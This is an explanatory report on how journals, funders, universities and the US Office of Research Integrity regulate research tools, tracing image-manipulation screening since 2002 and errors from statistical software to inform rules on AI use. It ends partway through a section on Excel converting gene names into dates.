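# Rules for AI use in research, and what earlier rules on images and statistical software achieved

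## Who makes rules for research tools, and how to tell whether a rule works

Rules for research tools are conditions that journals, funders, universities and similar bodies set for the instruments and software researchers use. Most cover tools that are prone to error or make cheating easy. Image editors such as Photoshop were an early case, because anyone can use them to remove a blemish or a result from a photograph of an experiment. Statistical packages and spreadsheets raised a different concern, that a user can get a wrong number without ever knowing it. The newest rules cover large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which write fluent text but sometimes invent data or cite papers that do not exist.

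Several bodies with very different powers govern research. A biologist who misuses a tool may have to answer to the journal that published her paper, the server that hosts an early version of it, the agency that paid for the work and the university that employs her.

### What each body can do to a researcher

A journal has little power beyond control over what it publishes. Before publication, an editor can reject a manuscript, sometimes without sending it to reviewers (a desk rejection; conference chairs can do the same). After publication, the editor can correct the paper, attach a formal warning called an expression of concern, or retract it. ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct*, a page of advice from a committee of medical editors, describes the usual steps. The editor follows an established procedure, considers telling the author's institution and funders, may publish an expression of concern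 while others investigate, and retracts the paper if the investigation proves misconduct. The retracted paper stays online, labeled as retracted. The editor can also ask the institution to vouch for the author's earlier papers in the journal.

Retraction can badly damage a career, but officially it exists to correct the literature, not to punish authors. *Amending the Scientific Record*, a page from the publisher MDPI, attributes this position to the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body for editors and publishers. Refusing an author's future papers is more clearly a punishment, and more disputed. *Should an author be banned and when?*, a 2013 Springer page, noted that COPE did not endorse bans, but said Springer's editors could still refuse papers in exceptional cases, such as those involving repeat offenders. Liz Wager, writing as chair of COPE, argued that editors should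 leave discipline to employers, who have stronger sanctions and should understand the background to the behaviour.

Preprint servers, websites that post manuscripts before peer review, can decline a submission or suspend an author's right to post. Suspension is a serious penalty in fields where most researchers read the preprint instead of waiting for the journal version.

Funders can enforce their rules by refusing or withdrawing money. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of the country's biomedical research, reminded researchers in May that it will not consider applications that AI has substantially developed (NIH, 2026). According to the NIH list reproduced in Ohio State's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Research Guidelines*, if the agency discovers the AI use after making an award, it may disallow costs, withhold future awards, and suspend or terminate the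 grant, while also referring the matter for a misconduct investigation. A more severe penalty is debarment, a government-wide procedure that excludes a person or organisation from federal awards for a period.

Universities, unlike journals, can take custody of laboratory notebooks, interview colleagues, and discipline or dismiss researchers. US regulations give them the main responsibility for responding to allegations about federally funded biomedical research. They begin with an inquiry, which should normally take no more than 90 days, to decide whether a full investigation is warranted. Only the investigation can lead to a finding of misconduct. Journals that wait for the result may leave an unreliable paper unretracted for a long time. COPE revised its retraction guidelines in 2025, and its chair gave concerns about the timeliness of retractions as one reason, according to Retraction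 Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. The new guidelines repeat that retraction notices should appear as soon as possible.

Sometimes one body writes a rule and another ends up checking whether it was followed. In September 2026 the president of Dartmouth College asked a committee to compare its provost's writings with the AI policies of the publications that had printed them. Despite what the committee called evidentiary limitations, Dartmouth's *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026) found that he had broken at least one publication's requirements, had failed to disclose AI use to a national newspaper whose policy required it, and had not been forthcoming. The committee was not running a formal complaint procedure and recommended no disciplinary action.

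### COPE, the ICMJE and the Office of Research Integrity

Three organisations come up in almost every dispute about research tools, and only one of them has the law behind it.

A group of medical editors founded COPE in 1997 to discuss cases such as plagiarism and faked data. Its members now come from all academic fields and include publishers and universities, though most are still editors. Critics say it lacks the power to enforce its guidelines. Its leaders largely agreed in a January 2023 statement, *A time to review and look forward*, which described COPE as a membership organisation run by volunteers, with advisory guidelines and no legal framework for regulating anyone. They added that they would welcome a national or global agency with legal powers to regulate. COPE does have a sanctions policy, which it adopted partly because its complaints process had no means of enforcement (COPE,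 2019). The policy applies to members who seriously or repeatedly depart from the principles they agreed to on joining, and gives COPE no power over individual scientists.

Editors of 17 journals, including *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, belong to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). The committee publishes recommendations on how to conduct, report and publish medical research, and added a section on AI in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026). Member journals can apply the recommendations to their own authors. Many other journals say they follow them, but the committee has "no authority to monitor or enforce" that use, according to ICMJE's *Who Should Use the Recommendations?*. For years it kept a public list of journals that claimed to comply. It dropped the list after learning that many of them did not, and that it could not verify which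 ones did (ICMJE, 2025). Counts of journal policies may therefore overstate progress, because a journal can publish a policy that no one enforces.

The US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) is part of the Department of Health and Human Services and oversees misconduct cases in research funded by NIH and related agencies. Its authority comes from a federal regulation, available in full in eCFR's *Title 42*, the government's online edition. Every institution that applies for or receives this funding must comply with the regulation, and a revised version has applied to all of them since the start of 2026. The regulation does not cover scientists who work on private money, or abroad without American funds.

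The US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) mostly reviews investigations that universities have already carried out. It usually publishes about ten misconduct findings a year. Retraction Watch's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* (2025) reports that it had published two with two weeks of the year left, the fewest since at least 2006. Staff cuts across its parent department had disrupted the office early that year. Published findings understate ORI's work because some cases close in other ways. Still, the research it oversees costs tens of billions of dollars a year, and even ten findings a year would do little to deter a researcher who weighs the odds of being caught.

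### Four kinds of rule

A **prohibition** forbids using a tool for some purpose. For example, NIH forbids its peer reviewers from using generative AI to write their critiques. Enforcing such a rule requires showing that the person used the tool, which is hard to do with text. AI-text detectors estimate the likelihood that an LLM wrote a passage, but an estimate is weak proof against a named individual. In guidance released in 2026, the Office of Research Integrity tells universities to look for evidence beyond detectors. Dartmouth's committee went further and used no detector.

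A **disclosure rule** lets researchers use a tool but requires them to report it. NIH advises researchers to describe their AI use in applications, manuscripts and talks. Disclosure takes honest researchers little effort and helps anyone who later tries to reproduce the work. But an author who says nothing is as hard to catch as one who breaks a prohibition, and people disagree about how much use is worth reporting. University of Arizona's *Generative AI in Research* refers researchers to a scheme that makes disclosure optional for fixing grammar and mandatory for drafting, but warns that ORI recommends naming any generative tool used in preparing a manuscript or grant. A researcher who discloses a use that her field would reject may still face a misconduct case.

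A third approach is to **check the work itself**, regardless of how the author produced it. A checker can look for duplicated patches in an image, as some journals have done since 2002, recalculate a statistic, or look up each reference. The checker need not prove which tool the author used, because a nonexistent reference is a fault whether a person or a program invented it. This approach is laborious because a person or program has to go through every paper, and it detects only the faults being checked for.

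**Limits on quantity** are the bluntest kind of rule. NIH accepts at most six applications per principal investigator per calendar year, partly because AI tools had increased the number of applications. NIH can enforce the cap just by counting applications. The cap applies equally to a careful applicant with seven good ideas and one with forty machine-written proposals, and it doesn't control the quality of the six applications it allows.

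### Misconduct and honest error

Penalties often depend on whether a fault counts as research misconduct, which US federal rules define as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines fabrication as making up data or results, and falsification as manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data, so that the record no longer represents the research accurately. Plagiarism is taking someone's ideas, processes, results or words without credit. Honest error does not count as misconduct. For a finding of misconduct, the conduct must depart significantly from what the relevant research community accepts, the person must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and the evidence must show that the allegation is more likely true than not.

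In a hypothetical case, Ana, a doctoral student, uses her phone to photograph a gel, a slab on which proteins separate into dark bands. The phone's camera software smooths the picture and erases one faint band, so her paper reports that the corresponding protein is absent. If she didn't know that phones do this, she made an honest error and did not commit misconduct, but the journal should still correct or retract the paper.

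Now suppose that the laboratory's scanner had shown the band, and that Ana saw both pictures and chose the phone's because her hypothesis predicted no band. The printed figure would be the same, but publishing it would be falsification. The case is less clear if the laboratory manual forbids photographing gels with a phone and Ana never read it. A committee could argue for a long time about whether that was reckless.

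The committee cannot know directly what Ana intended, so it looks at the circumstances. The Office of Research Integrity's *Honest Error* (2025) suggests asking whether the fault is a single slip or part of a pattern, whether an honest mistake is scientifically plausible, whether most of the errors favour the hypothesis, and whether the researcher took reasonable steps to correct the problem.

The regulation puts the burden of proving misconduct on the institution, which must give due weight to credible evidence of honest error. But according to the University of Arizona's summary of ORI's August 2026 AI guidance, which mentions phone cameras as tools that change data unnoticed, the researcher must prove the error was honest when a generative AI tool alters research data. Keeping the scanner file could help Ana do that.

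It is unclear when fabricated references count as research misconduct under the federal definition. In May 2026 NIH and ORI staff wrote that presenting non-existent references as real could amount to fabricating data. The August guidance seems narrower. By Arizona's account, an invented reference may fall outside the definition unless the references are themselves the data, as in a literature review. That leaves many such cases to journals, conferences and funders. Much careless AI use is also left to them, because the federal definition covers unintentional acts only when they are reckless. Spector-Bagdady, in *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI*, warns that unintentional fabrication, falsification and plagiarism may increase.

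### Filtering and deterrence

A rule can clean up the published literature without changing what anyone does. Imagine a journal that accepts 400 manuscripts a year, a quarter of which contain some fault, say a miscalculated statistic. The journal starts checking every accepted manuscript and makes the authors fix what it finds. Assume that the check never misses. Five years later there are two ways things might have gone:

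| | Faulty on arrival | Faulty in print |
|---|---|---|
| Before the checks | 100 of 400 | 100 of 400 |
| Year five, authors unchanged | 100 of 400 | 0 of 400 |
| Year five, authors more careful | 40 of 400 | 0 of 400 |

The middle row shows filtering alone. The journal removes faults before publication, but researchers keep producing them at the same rate. In the bottom row, researchers also change their behaviour, which is deterrence if they did so because they expected a check or a penalty. The rule will look equally successful in both rows to anyone who counts only published faults.

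A journal that only filters must pay for the checks for ever, and if it stops, the 100 faults return the next year. Other journals don't benefit, because the same authors send them the same faulty work.

Even if manuscripts arrive with fewer faults, the checks may not have deterred anyone. Authors may have made mistakes out of ignorance and learned from the corrections, which is still a good result. Or the sloppiest authors may have noticed the checks and submitted elsewhere, in which case the journal's numbers improve but research as a whole does not.

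### How to measure a rule's effect

The most common way to test a rule is to compare the rate of faults before and after it. Suppose that 25% of manuscripts arrived faulty before a rule and 15% did three years later. The rule might have caused the drop, but so might better software or new training at universities. Editors also often act after a scandal, when faults are unusually common, and the rate might have fallen anyway. And if the rule makes people search harder for faults, they can find more even as the true number falls.

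Comparison with similar journals that did not adopt the rule gives a much better estimate of its effect. If their rate fell from 25% to 19% over the same years, six of the ten points would probably have come without the rule, which leaves an estimated effect of four. This estimate is right only if both groups would have moved in parallel without the rule, which is doubtful when the journals that adopt rules are the ones whose editors already cared most. Authors also submit to both groups, so habits they learn under the rule carry over to journals without it and make the effect look smaller than it is.

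A randomised trial deals with the first of these problems by assigning the rule at random. An editor might check a random half of incoming manuscripts, then compare how many faults remain in each half after publication. With enough manuscripts, the two halves should differ little except in the check. But these authors finished their work before the editor chose which manuscripts to check, so the trial can show how well the check catches faults before publication and almost nothing about whether it deters them. To learn whether a rule changes behaviour, the experimenter has to assign and announce it before researchers do the work. A funder could tell a random half of its new grant holders that it will audit their data, and then audit both halves.

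## Image manipulation and the screening of papers since 2002

The *Journal of Cell Biology*, published by Rockefeller University Press, began checking the images in every accepted paper in 2002. It had moved to electronic submission the previous December. Mike Rossner, the managing editor, was reformatting unusable PowerPoint images from one of the first electronic manuscripts when he noticed that some had been altered. Tompa's *Finding the false* quotes him as saying that the journal decided "right then" to monitor the images in all accepted manuscripts.

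Rossner (2002), in *Figure manipulation*, worried that reviewers would catch fewer altered images, because most of them printed the electronic file and read the printout, which hides marks that show up on a screen or a glossy photograph. The journal therefore had specialists examine the image files after acceptance. If the specialists had concerns, the authors had to send in the original data behind the figure. Rossner did not claim that researchers were altering more images than before.

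### What authors may adjust

Many of the disputed pictures show Western blots. To make one, a researcher separates the proteins in several samples, transfers them to a membrane and applies an antibody that sticks to the protein of interest. Each sample has its own lane, where the protein appears as a dark band. A darker band usually means more protein, so darkening a single band changes a result.

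In 2004 Rossner and the cell biologist Kenneth Yamada explained the journal's rules. Authors may change the brightness or contrast of a whole image as long as nothing in the original disappears. They may not enhance, hide, move, delete or add a particular feature. They may make adjustments that affect some shades more than others, such as changes to gamma, if they say so in the figure legend. They may also cut a lane out of a gel and close the gap if they leave a thin line at the join. They may not set bands from different gels side by side to compare amounts of protein.

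Suppose a scanner records each point of a blot as a number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The blot has one strong band, one faint band and a grey background.

| | Strong band | Faint band | Background | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scan | 50 | 180 | 200 | |
| Whole image: multiply by 1.2, subtract 10 | 50 | 206 | 230 | Yes |
| Whole image: multiply by 2, subtract 100 | 0 | 255 | 255 | No |
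| Faint band only: subtract 80 | 50 | 100 | 200 | No |

The first adjustment makes the faint band slightly easier to see. The second also treats every point alike, but it pushes the faint band and the background past the top of the scale, where both become pure white. A reader would conclude that the second protein was absent. In the last row, the author has darkened only one band, and a reader would conclude that the sample held far more protein than it did.

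Journals had made rules about digital images before 2002. An early disclosure rule dates from 1992, when the board responsible for *Molecular and Cellular Biology* told authors to describe in the figure legend the software and hardware used to make any computer-generated image. At the *Journal of Cell Biology*, someone also examined the images themselves.

### How the check works

A production editor opens each image file in Photoshop and turns the brightness and contrast up and down. This can reveal a pasted patch, because the patch rarely matches its surroundings exactly. If a blot's background has a brightness of 200 and the patch's background 203, nobody will see the difference on a normal screen. Stretching the contrast until those three steps become 45 makes the patch stand out as a rectangle. *The 1-h fraud detection challenge* demonstrates the effect with a microscope image into which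 its author had pasted false parts. Changing the brightness exposed boxes around them.

The editor also looks for straight lines beside a band, smudges, bands with identical outlines, and repeating textures where someone has copied clean background over a blemish. If something looks wrong, the journal asks the authors for the unprocessed data and compares it with the figure. Usually the authors remake the figure within the rules. If the editors decide that the alteration affected how the data should be interpreted, they revoke the acceptance, and in the rare cases of suspected misconduct they inform the authors' institution. The check adds about 30 minutes per paper, according to *Journals Find Fakery in Many Images Submitted to Support Research* (Young, 2008).

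An editor can only find faults that leave traces in the picture. A genuine, untouched photograph of the wrong experiment would pass.

In the most notorious case of the period, the South Korean researcher Woo Suk Hwang published fraudulent stem-cell papers in *Science*. The journal's editors said that image screening would not have found the problems. Rossner (2007) disagreed in an editorial, *Hwang case review committee misses the mark*. He adjusted the tones of one published figure and showed that two pictures supposedly of different cell lines were identical. He conceded that the journal might still have published the paper if the authors had blamed a clerical error.

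### What the journal found

The journal's screening found many problems from the start. Pearson reported in *Nature* in 2005 that Rossner estimated roughly 20% of accepted manuscripts had at least one figure that needed to be remade. By January 2006 the share was 25%, according to United Press International's *Now you see it; now you think you see it* (2006). The journal's editor, Ira Mellman, said that most authors settled the matter by supplying originals and that "in 1 percent of the cases" they had committed fraud. He could have meant 1% of accepted papers or 1% of the suspicious ones. The first reading fits better with the later count Young gives of 25 rejections among 250 papers with questionable figures.

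Most of the other authors seem not to have known they were doing anything wrong. Pearson describes a postdoctoral researcher who moved bands around in Photoshop for a paper in *Nature Cell Biology* and thought this was acceptable. The original data supported his conclusions, and the journal printed corrected figures.

Deliberate manipulation could bring serious penalties. In 2005 an editor at the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* spot-checked a figure by a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Pennsylvania and saw the same bands pasted in repeatedly, some of them flipped. The US Office of Research Integrity found improper manipulation in that figure and in images for papers in three other journals. Two of those journals retracted papers. The researcher resigned and lost access to US government grants for five years. She found a new post in Canada, outside the office's jurisdiction.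 The director of her old laboratory began checking every image himself.

The *Journal of Cell Biology* apparently did not receive fewer bad figures, as it should have if many laboratories had reacted that way. The Overcoming Bias blog post *See, But Don't Believe* quotes a news report in *Science* saying that the 25% had "held steady" over the four years of screening. We would expect a steady rate if screening caught faulty submissions without deterring them.

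The evidence is thin, though. The same *Science* report suggested that the journal's screener had become unusually good at finding modifications. If authors had become a little more careful as she became more observant, the two changes could have cancelled out. Many authors in the fourth year had also presumably never submitted to the journal before, so they had no experience of the check to learn from.

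Authors whose papers failed screening at one journal could also submit them to another. Rossner told Young that his journal had revoked its acceptance of one paper, which another journal then published with the same faults. Many journals had copied the *Journal of Cell Biology*'s standards into their instructions for authors, but in his 2007 editorial Rossner complained that most did no routine screening and so misled readers about what they enforced. The Nature group's research journals began checking two randomly chosen papers per issue in 2007. By the following May they had not rejected any paper as a result.

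### Duplicated images in 40 journals

Until 2016 nobody had measured the problem across a large number of journals. In *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016) examined 20,621 papers containing the words "Western blot", published in 40 journals between 1995 and 2014. Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist, checked the images in every paper by eye, and adjusted the colours with her Mac's standard image viewer when she suspected a problem. Her two co-authors then examined each suspect figure independently. A paper counted only if all three agreed, which they did for about 90% of the papers she had picked out.

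The researchers found inappropriate duplication in 782 papers, or 3.8%. In 230 of these, the same picture appeared twice, unchanged, as if it showed two experiments, which is an easy mistake when assembling a figure. In another 356, the second copy was shifted, rotated or flipped, and in the other 196 someone had altered the image itself, for instance by copying bands within a blot. The last two groups are harder to explain as accidents, though the researchers could not establish intent.

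The 3.8% is much lower than the 25% at the *Journal of Cell Biology* partly because Bik and her co-authors counted fewer kinds of fault. They ignored unmarked joins between lanes and cosmetic cleaning of backgrounds, both of which break that journal's rules, and looked for repeats only within a single paper. Other samples have produced much higher rates. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* reports image problems in 40% of papers on animal studies of one type of bleeding around the brain, and cites a Danish study that found inappropriate duplication in 19% of preclinical papers on depression.

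The rate stayed below 2% until 2002, jumped to 3.6% in 2003 and then remained around 4% or higher. Digital editing may have caused the increase, but older papers also had lower-resolution figures, in which duplication is harder to see.

The differences between journals are more relevant to screening. The *Journal of Cell Biology* had the lowest rate of image duplication, 0.3%, and the *International Journal of Oncology* had the highest, 12.4%. Bik and colleagues took the low figure as a sign that the journal's checks had worked. That is plausible, especially since a quarter of the manuscripts it accepted had been arriving with some kind of image fault. But the journals also differ in many other ways. Those with higher impact factors (a measure of how often other papers cite them) tended to have fewer duplications whether or not they screened, and their authors may take more care. The survey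 also did not adjust for the number of images in a paper.

The team also examined 2,425 other papers by researchers who had been first or last author on one of 559 problematic papers. Of these, 11.1% also contained duplicated images, about three times the rate in the main sample. Some researchers or laboratories evidently handle images badly out of habit, so a journal that wants to deter this would have to change those habits.

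### Before and after at *Molecular and Cellular Biology*

A follow-up study of a single journal came closer to testing a rule. In 2013, *Molecular and Cellular Biology*, published by the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), began having image specialists check accepted papers. In *Analysis and Correction of Inappropriate Image Duplication*, Bik, Fang and colleagues (2018) examined 960 papers the journal published from 2009 to 2016, using the same criteria as before, and found inappropriate duplications in 59 (6.1%). The average share of papers with such duplications was 7.08% before screening began and 3.96% afterwards.

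The journal contacted the authors and compared their original data with the published figures. It corrected 41 papers, retracted five and took no action on 13, for reasons that included the laboratory's closure, a satisfactory explanation, and a policy of not pursuing allegations more than six years old. Most of the duplications appeared to be mistakes in assembling figures.

Bik and her colleagues extrapolated from the five retractions to biomedicine as a whole, and their estimate made headlines. As Bik explains in Retraction Watch's *35,000 papers may need to be retracted for image doctoring* (2018), they started with 8.8 million publications, assumed that 3.8% had duplicated images and that about a tenth of those deserved retraction, and arrived at 35,000, with a confidence interval from about 6,600 to 87,000. The estimate is probably even less certain than that range implies, because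 the 3.8% comes from papers that mention Western blots, and a great many biomedical papers contain no such images.

The fall from 7.08% to 3.96% is limited evidence that screening worked. The sample is small for this purpose, and a rough calculation gives a 95% interval for the fall that runs from almost nothing to about six percentage points. There was also no comparison group, and duplication may have been falling elsewhere. In the 2016 survey, the rate dropped to 2.2% in 2014, the final year, among the 16 journals for which the team had papers from all 20 years. A single year is weak evidence of a trend, but it suggests that *Molecular and Cellular Biology* might have improved somewhat without its checks.

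The checks may not have been able to filter out many duplications. Ferric Fang, a co-author of both studies, told Retraction Watch that the journal's staff were looking for obvious splicing and similar breaches of its guidelines, and that the process was not designed to find the duplications that Bik could spot. It might have caught or deterred some incidentally. So filtering may explain only part of the fall. Authors may have become more careful with all their images once they knew that specialists would examine them. Reviewers may also have improved, as Bik thought. The study cannot separate these explanations.

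The same journal was still receiving papers with image concerns some five years after the image specialists had started work. In a two-month trial, staff screened accepted papers before publication and found concerns in 12 of 83 manuscripts, or 14.5%.

### What the checks cost

The staff of *Molecular and Cellular Biology* spent an average of six hours per paper resolving a duplication after publication, compared with 30 minutes per problematic paper for screening and correction before publication. Bik and colleagues concluded that early screening saves staff time.

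Whether screening saves time depends on how a journal counts the hours spent on papers that turn out to be fine. At the *Journal of Cell Biology*, the check took about half an hour per paper, whether or not it found a problem. At that rate, screening all 960 papers in the study would have taken 480 hours, while correcting the 59 faulty ones afterwards at six hours each would have taken 354. Screening clearly saves time only if staff can clear a good paper in much less than half an hour.

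A journal also spends the six hours only if someone notices the fault. The Scientist's *Journal cleans up image archives* reports on the first two retractions and eight corrections from the journal's review of its old papers. None of the ten had drawn criticism before on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published research. Without the review, the journal might have spent no time on them, and readers would have gone on relying on the wrong images. A count of staff hours leaves out that harm, and preventing it is probably the better argument for screening.

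### Do authors learn from being caught?

The best available evidence on deterrence comes from the American Physiological Society, which followed individual authors over time. Between 2010 and 2012 it introduced image checks for accepted papers at seven of its journals. Scheman and Bennett's *Assessing the Outcomes of Introducing a Digital Image Quality Control Review* gives counts of the results.

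The screening worked. In 2009, before the checks, 22 of the 25 image queries ended in a published correction. In 2016 none of the 71 did, and in 65 of those cases the authors revised the figure before publication. From 2013, the share of articles that led to a query also fell by about 0.7 percentage points a year.

Between 2013 and 2015 the journals queried 326 corresponding authors. Of these, 190 later submitted another manuscript, and eight received a second query. By comparison, 190 average authors with one checked paper each would have received about 12 queries, since the journals queried roughly 6.5% of articles in those years. But these authors were probably worse than average. If they had resembled the repeat offenders in the 2016 survey, whose other papers had three times the usual rate of duplications, the expected number would be about 36.

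Eight is far below 36, which suggests that authors learn something from a query. But the comparison favors the journals, because they checked papers only after acceptance, so a returning author whose manuscript failed peer review never faced a second check. The other 136 authors did not return during the study, and some may have taken their figures to journals that checked less. Scheman and Bennett also had no comparison group of authors whose faults went unqueried. Even a real improvement could reflect learning rather than deterrence, and if authors learn only after being caught, the checks will do little about people submitting for the first time.

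### Automated checking

Publishers have wanted to automate image screening for almost as long as they have been doing it, but early software was poor. By 2008 the printing company Cadmus was selling an automated service, and the *Journal of Biological Chemistry* paid $30 per paper to have it check 20 to 30 suspicious manuscripts a year. Rossner tried an early version and found that it missed blatant deletions and duplications. In a later test it caught 10 of 22 images in which people had already found manipulation. He thought such software was worse than nothing because it gave readers false confidence. In 2023, when publishers were planning a shared hub to compare each submission with thousands of others, *Publishers should be transparent about the capabilities and limitations of software* in The Scholarly Kitchen presented his argument that they should disclose what their tools can and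 cannot detect.

By then the tools had become much better at finding duplicates. The American Association for Cancer Research tested one, Proofig, at nine journals from January 2021 to May 2022. An editor chose manuscripts with suitable images, ran them through the program and reviewed the matches before writing to the authors. Evanko reports in *Use of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool for Detecting Image Duplication* that 195 of 1,367 manuscripts, or 14%, contained real duplications. Only 12 of the 207 queries to authors proved mistaken. Authors said 63% of the duplications were unintentional and another 28% were deliberate choices about presentation, such as showing the same control image twice.

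Five editors also checked 27 manuscripts by hand and then again with the program's help. They found five duplications by hand, taking eight minutes per manuscript, and 11 with the program, taking 4.4 minutes. Having already seen the manuscripts may explain some of the time saved, but probably not why they found more than twice as many duplications.

ASM went further and adopted a rival program, Imagetwin, at all 15 of its journals. The program compares the images in a manuscript with one another and with a database of published pictures. *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* (Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure during the first year, from March 2023. When the software flagged a match, an image specialist looked at it, then laid one picture over the other in Photoshop and subtracted one from the other. Identical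 pixels give zero, so a true duplicate turns completely black. Only matches that passed all three steps went to the ethics staff, who wrote to the authors and held the paper until the authors replied.

Staff screened 2,627 accepted manuscripts in this way and found an image problem in 410. Duplication accounted for 248 of them, unacknowledged splicing for 125 and enhancement of part of an image for 37. The editors consulted more widely on 12 difficult cases and withdrew the acceptance in six of those. Most of the rest were accidents, such as a placeholder image that nobody had replaced.

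Duplications appeared in 9.4% of the manuscripts that the software screened in the study by Chaturvedi and colleagues. This is the closer comparison with the 3.8% in the 2016 survey, which covered only papers likely to contain blots. Chaturvedi and colleagues instead compare the survey with a rate of 3.9%, and conclude that the problem has not grown. They get that rate by dividing by all 6,416 accepted manuscripts, including thousands that the software did not screen. The higher rate among screened manuscripts doesn't prove that authors have become more careless, since the software can find matches that a person would miss, including some with earlier publications.

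ASM had employed specialists since 2013 to look for splicing and uneven enhancement, yet a decade later nearly 5% of screened manuscripts still arrived with unmarked splices. Overall, 15.6% had some image problem, compared with 14.5% in the small trial at *Molecular and Cellular Biology* several years earlier. The journals and methods differ, so the similarity may be partly chance, but these figures give no sign that ten years of checking had made authors much more careful before submitting.

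Resolving a case before publication took an average of 1.5 hours of staff time and about 14 emails, compared with up to 10 hours after publication. ASM has since moved the software check to the revision stage, before acceptance, so editors no longer have to withdraw a decision they have already announced. By 2019, EMBO Press, another biology publisher, was already checking all images before acceptance (EMBO, 2019). *Science* has adopted Proofig. These programs still work only on certain kinds of picture. In the ASM trial, Imagetwin could not find problems in graphs, sketches or line drawings.

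### AI-generated images

Software that looks for duplicates cannot detect a new blot or field of cells from an image generator if it matches no published picture. Adjusting the contrast may not help either, because an image generated as a whole need not contain a pasted patch with visible edges. Duplicate detection should still catch less careful uses of AI, for example when a paper mill, a business that sells fake papers, puts the same generated picture into several manuscripts and the database includes one of them. It might also catch a real image altered with AI, if enough of the original remains.

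Detecting a new synthetic image requires a different sort of program that estimates from the picture itself whether a camera or a generator made it. In August 2025 Chaturvedi and colleagues wrote that such tools were still under development and not consistently reliable. Journals that forbid AI-made figures therefore cannot count on software to detect them.

Editors can still ask for the original data, as Rossner did in 2002. The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* has required authors to submit uncropped, unedited blots since 2012, and its staff compare them with the published versions. Someone could also generate a false original, but it would have to agree with the figure, and perhaps with the instrument's files and the laboratory's notes. In the six cases where ASM withdrew an acceptance, the authors had failed to supply the original data or a satisfactory explanation, and the editors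 did not have to prove how the images were made.

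## Errors from statistical software and spreadsheets

An editor who doubts a photograph of a gel can ask for the original, but a wrong number is harder to notice. Epidemiologists, geneticists and brain-imaging researchers have all published errors that their software introduced during ordinary use. Psychologists have published many others by misreporting the results of statistical tests. Few of these authors know about their errors, so threatening them would probably achieve little. People trying to reduce errors have mostly warned researchers, repaired the tools or checked the results.

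### A default setting and deaths from air pollution

During the 1990s many epidemiologists compared daily deaths in a city with pollution levels on the same day or the days just before. A common measure was PM10, airborne particles less than 10 micrometres across. Weather and season affect both pollution and deaths, so they had to separate those effects from the effect of the particles. Most used a generalized additive model, which fits one smooth curve for the time of year, another for temperature, and a single number for pollution.

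A computer fits this kind of model in repeated passes. It first estimates the pollution effect as if season and weather did not matter, then fits the curves to what is left over, and then re-estimates the pollution effect with the curves in place. If deaths and pollution peak in the same season, the first estimate is too high because it includes some of the seasonal deaths. Each later pass removes part of this error.

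Suppose the true pollution effect is 0.20, the seasonal effect is 1.00, and pollution and season have a correlation of 0.6. The successive estimates of the pollution effect are then 0.80, 0.42, 0.28, 0.23 and 0.21, approaching 0.20. A program that stops as soon as a pass changes the estimate by less than 0.1 will report 0.23, about 14% too high.

By default, version 3.4 of S-PLUS, a commercial statistics package, stopped fitting a model once a measure of fit changed by less than 0.001, or after 10 passes. Dominici, McDermott and colleagues (2002) showed in *On the Use of Generalized Additive Models in Time-Series Studies* that this was too early for studies of air pollution, whose effect on daily deaths is very small. They generated 1,000 artificial series of daily deaths modelled on Pittsburgh, with a true effect of 0.51% more deaths for every extra 10 micrograms of PM10 per cubic metre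 of air. The default settings overestimated the effect by 36% on average. With much stricter settings, the overestimate fell to 7%.

The Johns Hopkins University team had used the default settings in its own study of the 90 largest US cities, one of the most prominent studies in the field. It reran the analysis with strict settings, and then with a simpler type of model that does not need the same procedure. The last column below shows what the results would mean in a city where 50 people die on an average day.

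| Analysis of the 90 cities | Extra deaths per 10 micrograms of PM10 | In a city with 50 deaths a day |
|---|---|---|
| Original, default settings | 0.41% | One extra death every 5 days |
| Same model, strict settings | 0.27% | One every 7 days |
| Simpler model | 0.21% | One every 9 or 10 days |

The corrected effect was a third to a half smaller, but still clearly above zero. *New Problems for an Old Design* (Samet, Dominici and colleagues, 2002) warned against treating any one model as correct and urged researchers to report how much their results depended on the choice of model. It also discussed a separate fault that other researchers had found in the same S-PLUS function. This fault could make estimates look more precise than they were, and stricter settings did not fix it.

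When the news came, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was reviewing the evidence for its national limits on particles, and many of the studies it relied on had used the model. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Particulate Matter Air Quality Standards*, the agency and its scientific advisers identified about 40 studies in the summer of 2002 and asked the authors to redo their analyses. The Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and car manufacturers fund jointly, reviewed the new results and published them in *Revised Analyses of Time-Series Studies of Air Pollution and Health* (2003). The estimates fell overall, by amounts that varied a lot between studies, but the link between particles and illness or death remained. Dominici, McDermott and Hastie note in *Improved Semi-Parametric Time Series Models of Air Pollution and Mortality* that the discovery delayed the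 EPA's review. The agency issued the final document in October 2004.

Journals rarely manage to correct as many as 40 studies at once, as the slow cleanup of duplicated images showed. In this case, the EPA had a list of the studies that mattered, needed the right numbers, and did not have to accuse anyone. The authors, presumably, wanted their work to count in the review.

The vendor changed the defaults in version 6.1 of S-PLUS, cutting the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0000001 and raising the limit from 10 passes to 30. These settings were still looser than the ones Dominici and colleagues recommended, but they protected everyone who installed the new version, even those who had never heard of the problem. This mattered because using the defaults had been standard practice in the field until the Johns Hopkins team investigated the problem. It is unclear how quickly researchers upgraded.

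### Gene names that turn into dates

Microsoft Excel converts text that looks like a date into a date. A geneticist who pastes a list containing *SEPT2* and *MARCH1*, the former names of two human genes, gets 2-Sep and 1-Mar. An identifier such as 2310009E13 becomes 2.31E+19, because Excel treats the E as scientific notation. By default, Excel shows no message when it makes these changes. It stores a date as a count of days since the start of 1900, so if someone later formats the column as numbers, a *SEPT2* typed in 2016 becomes 42615.

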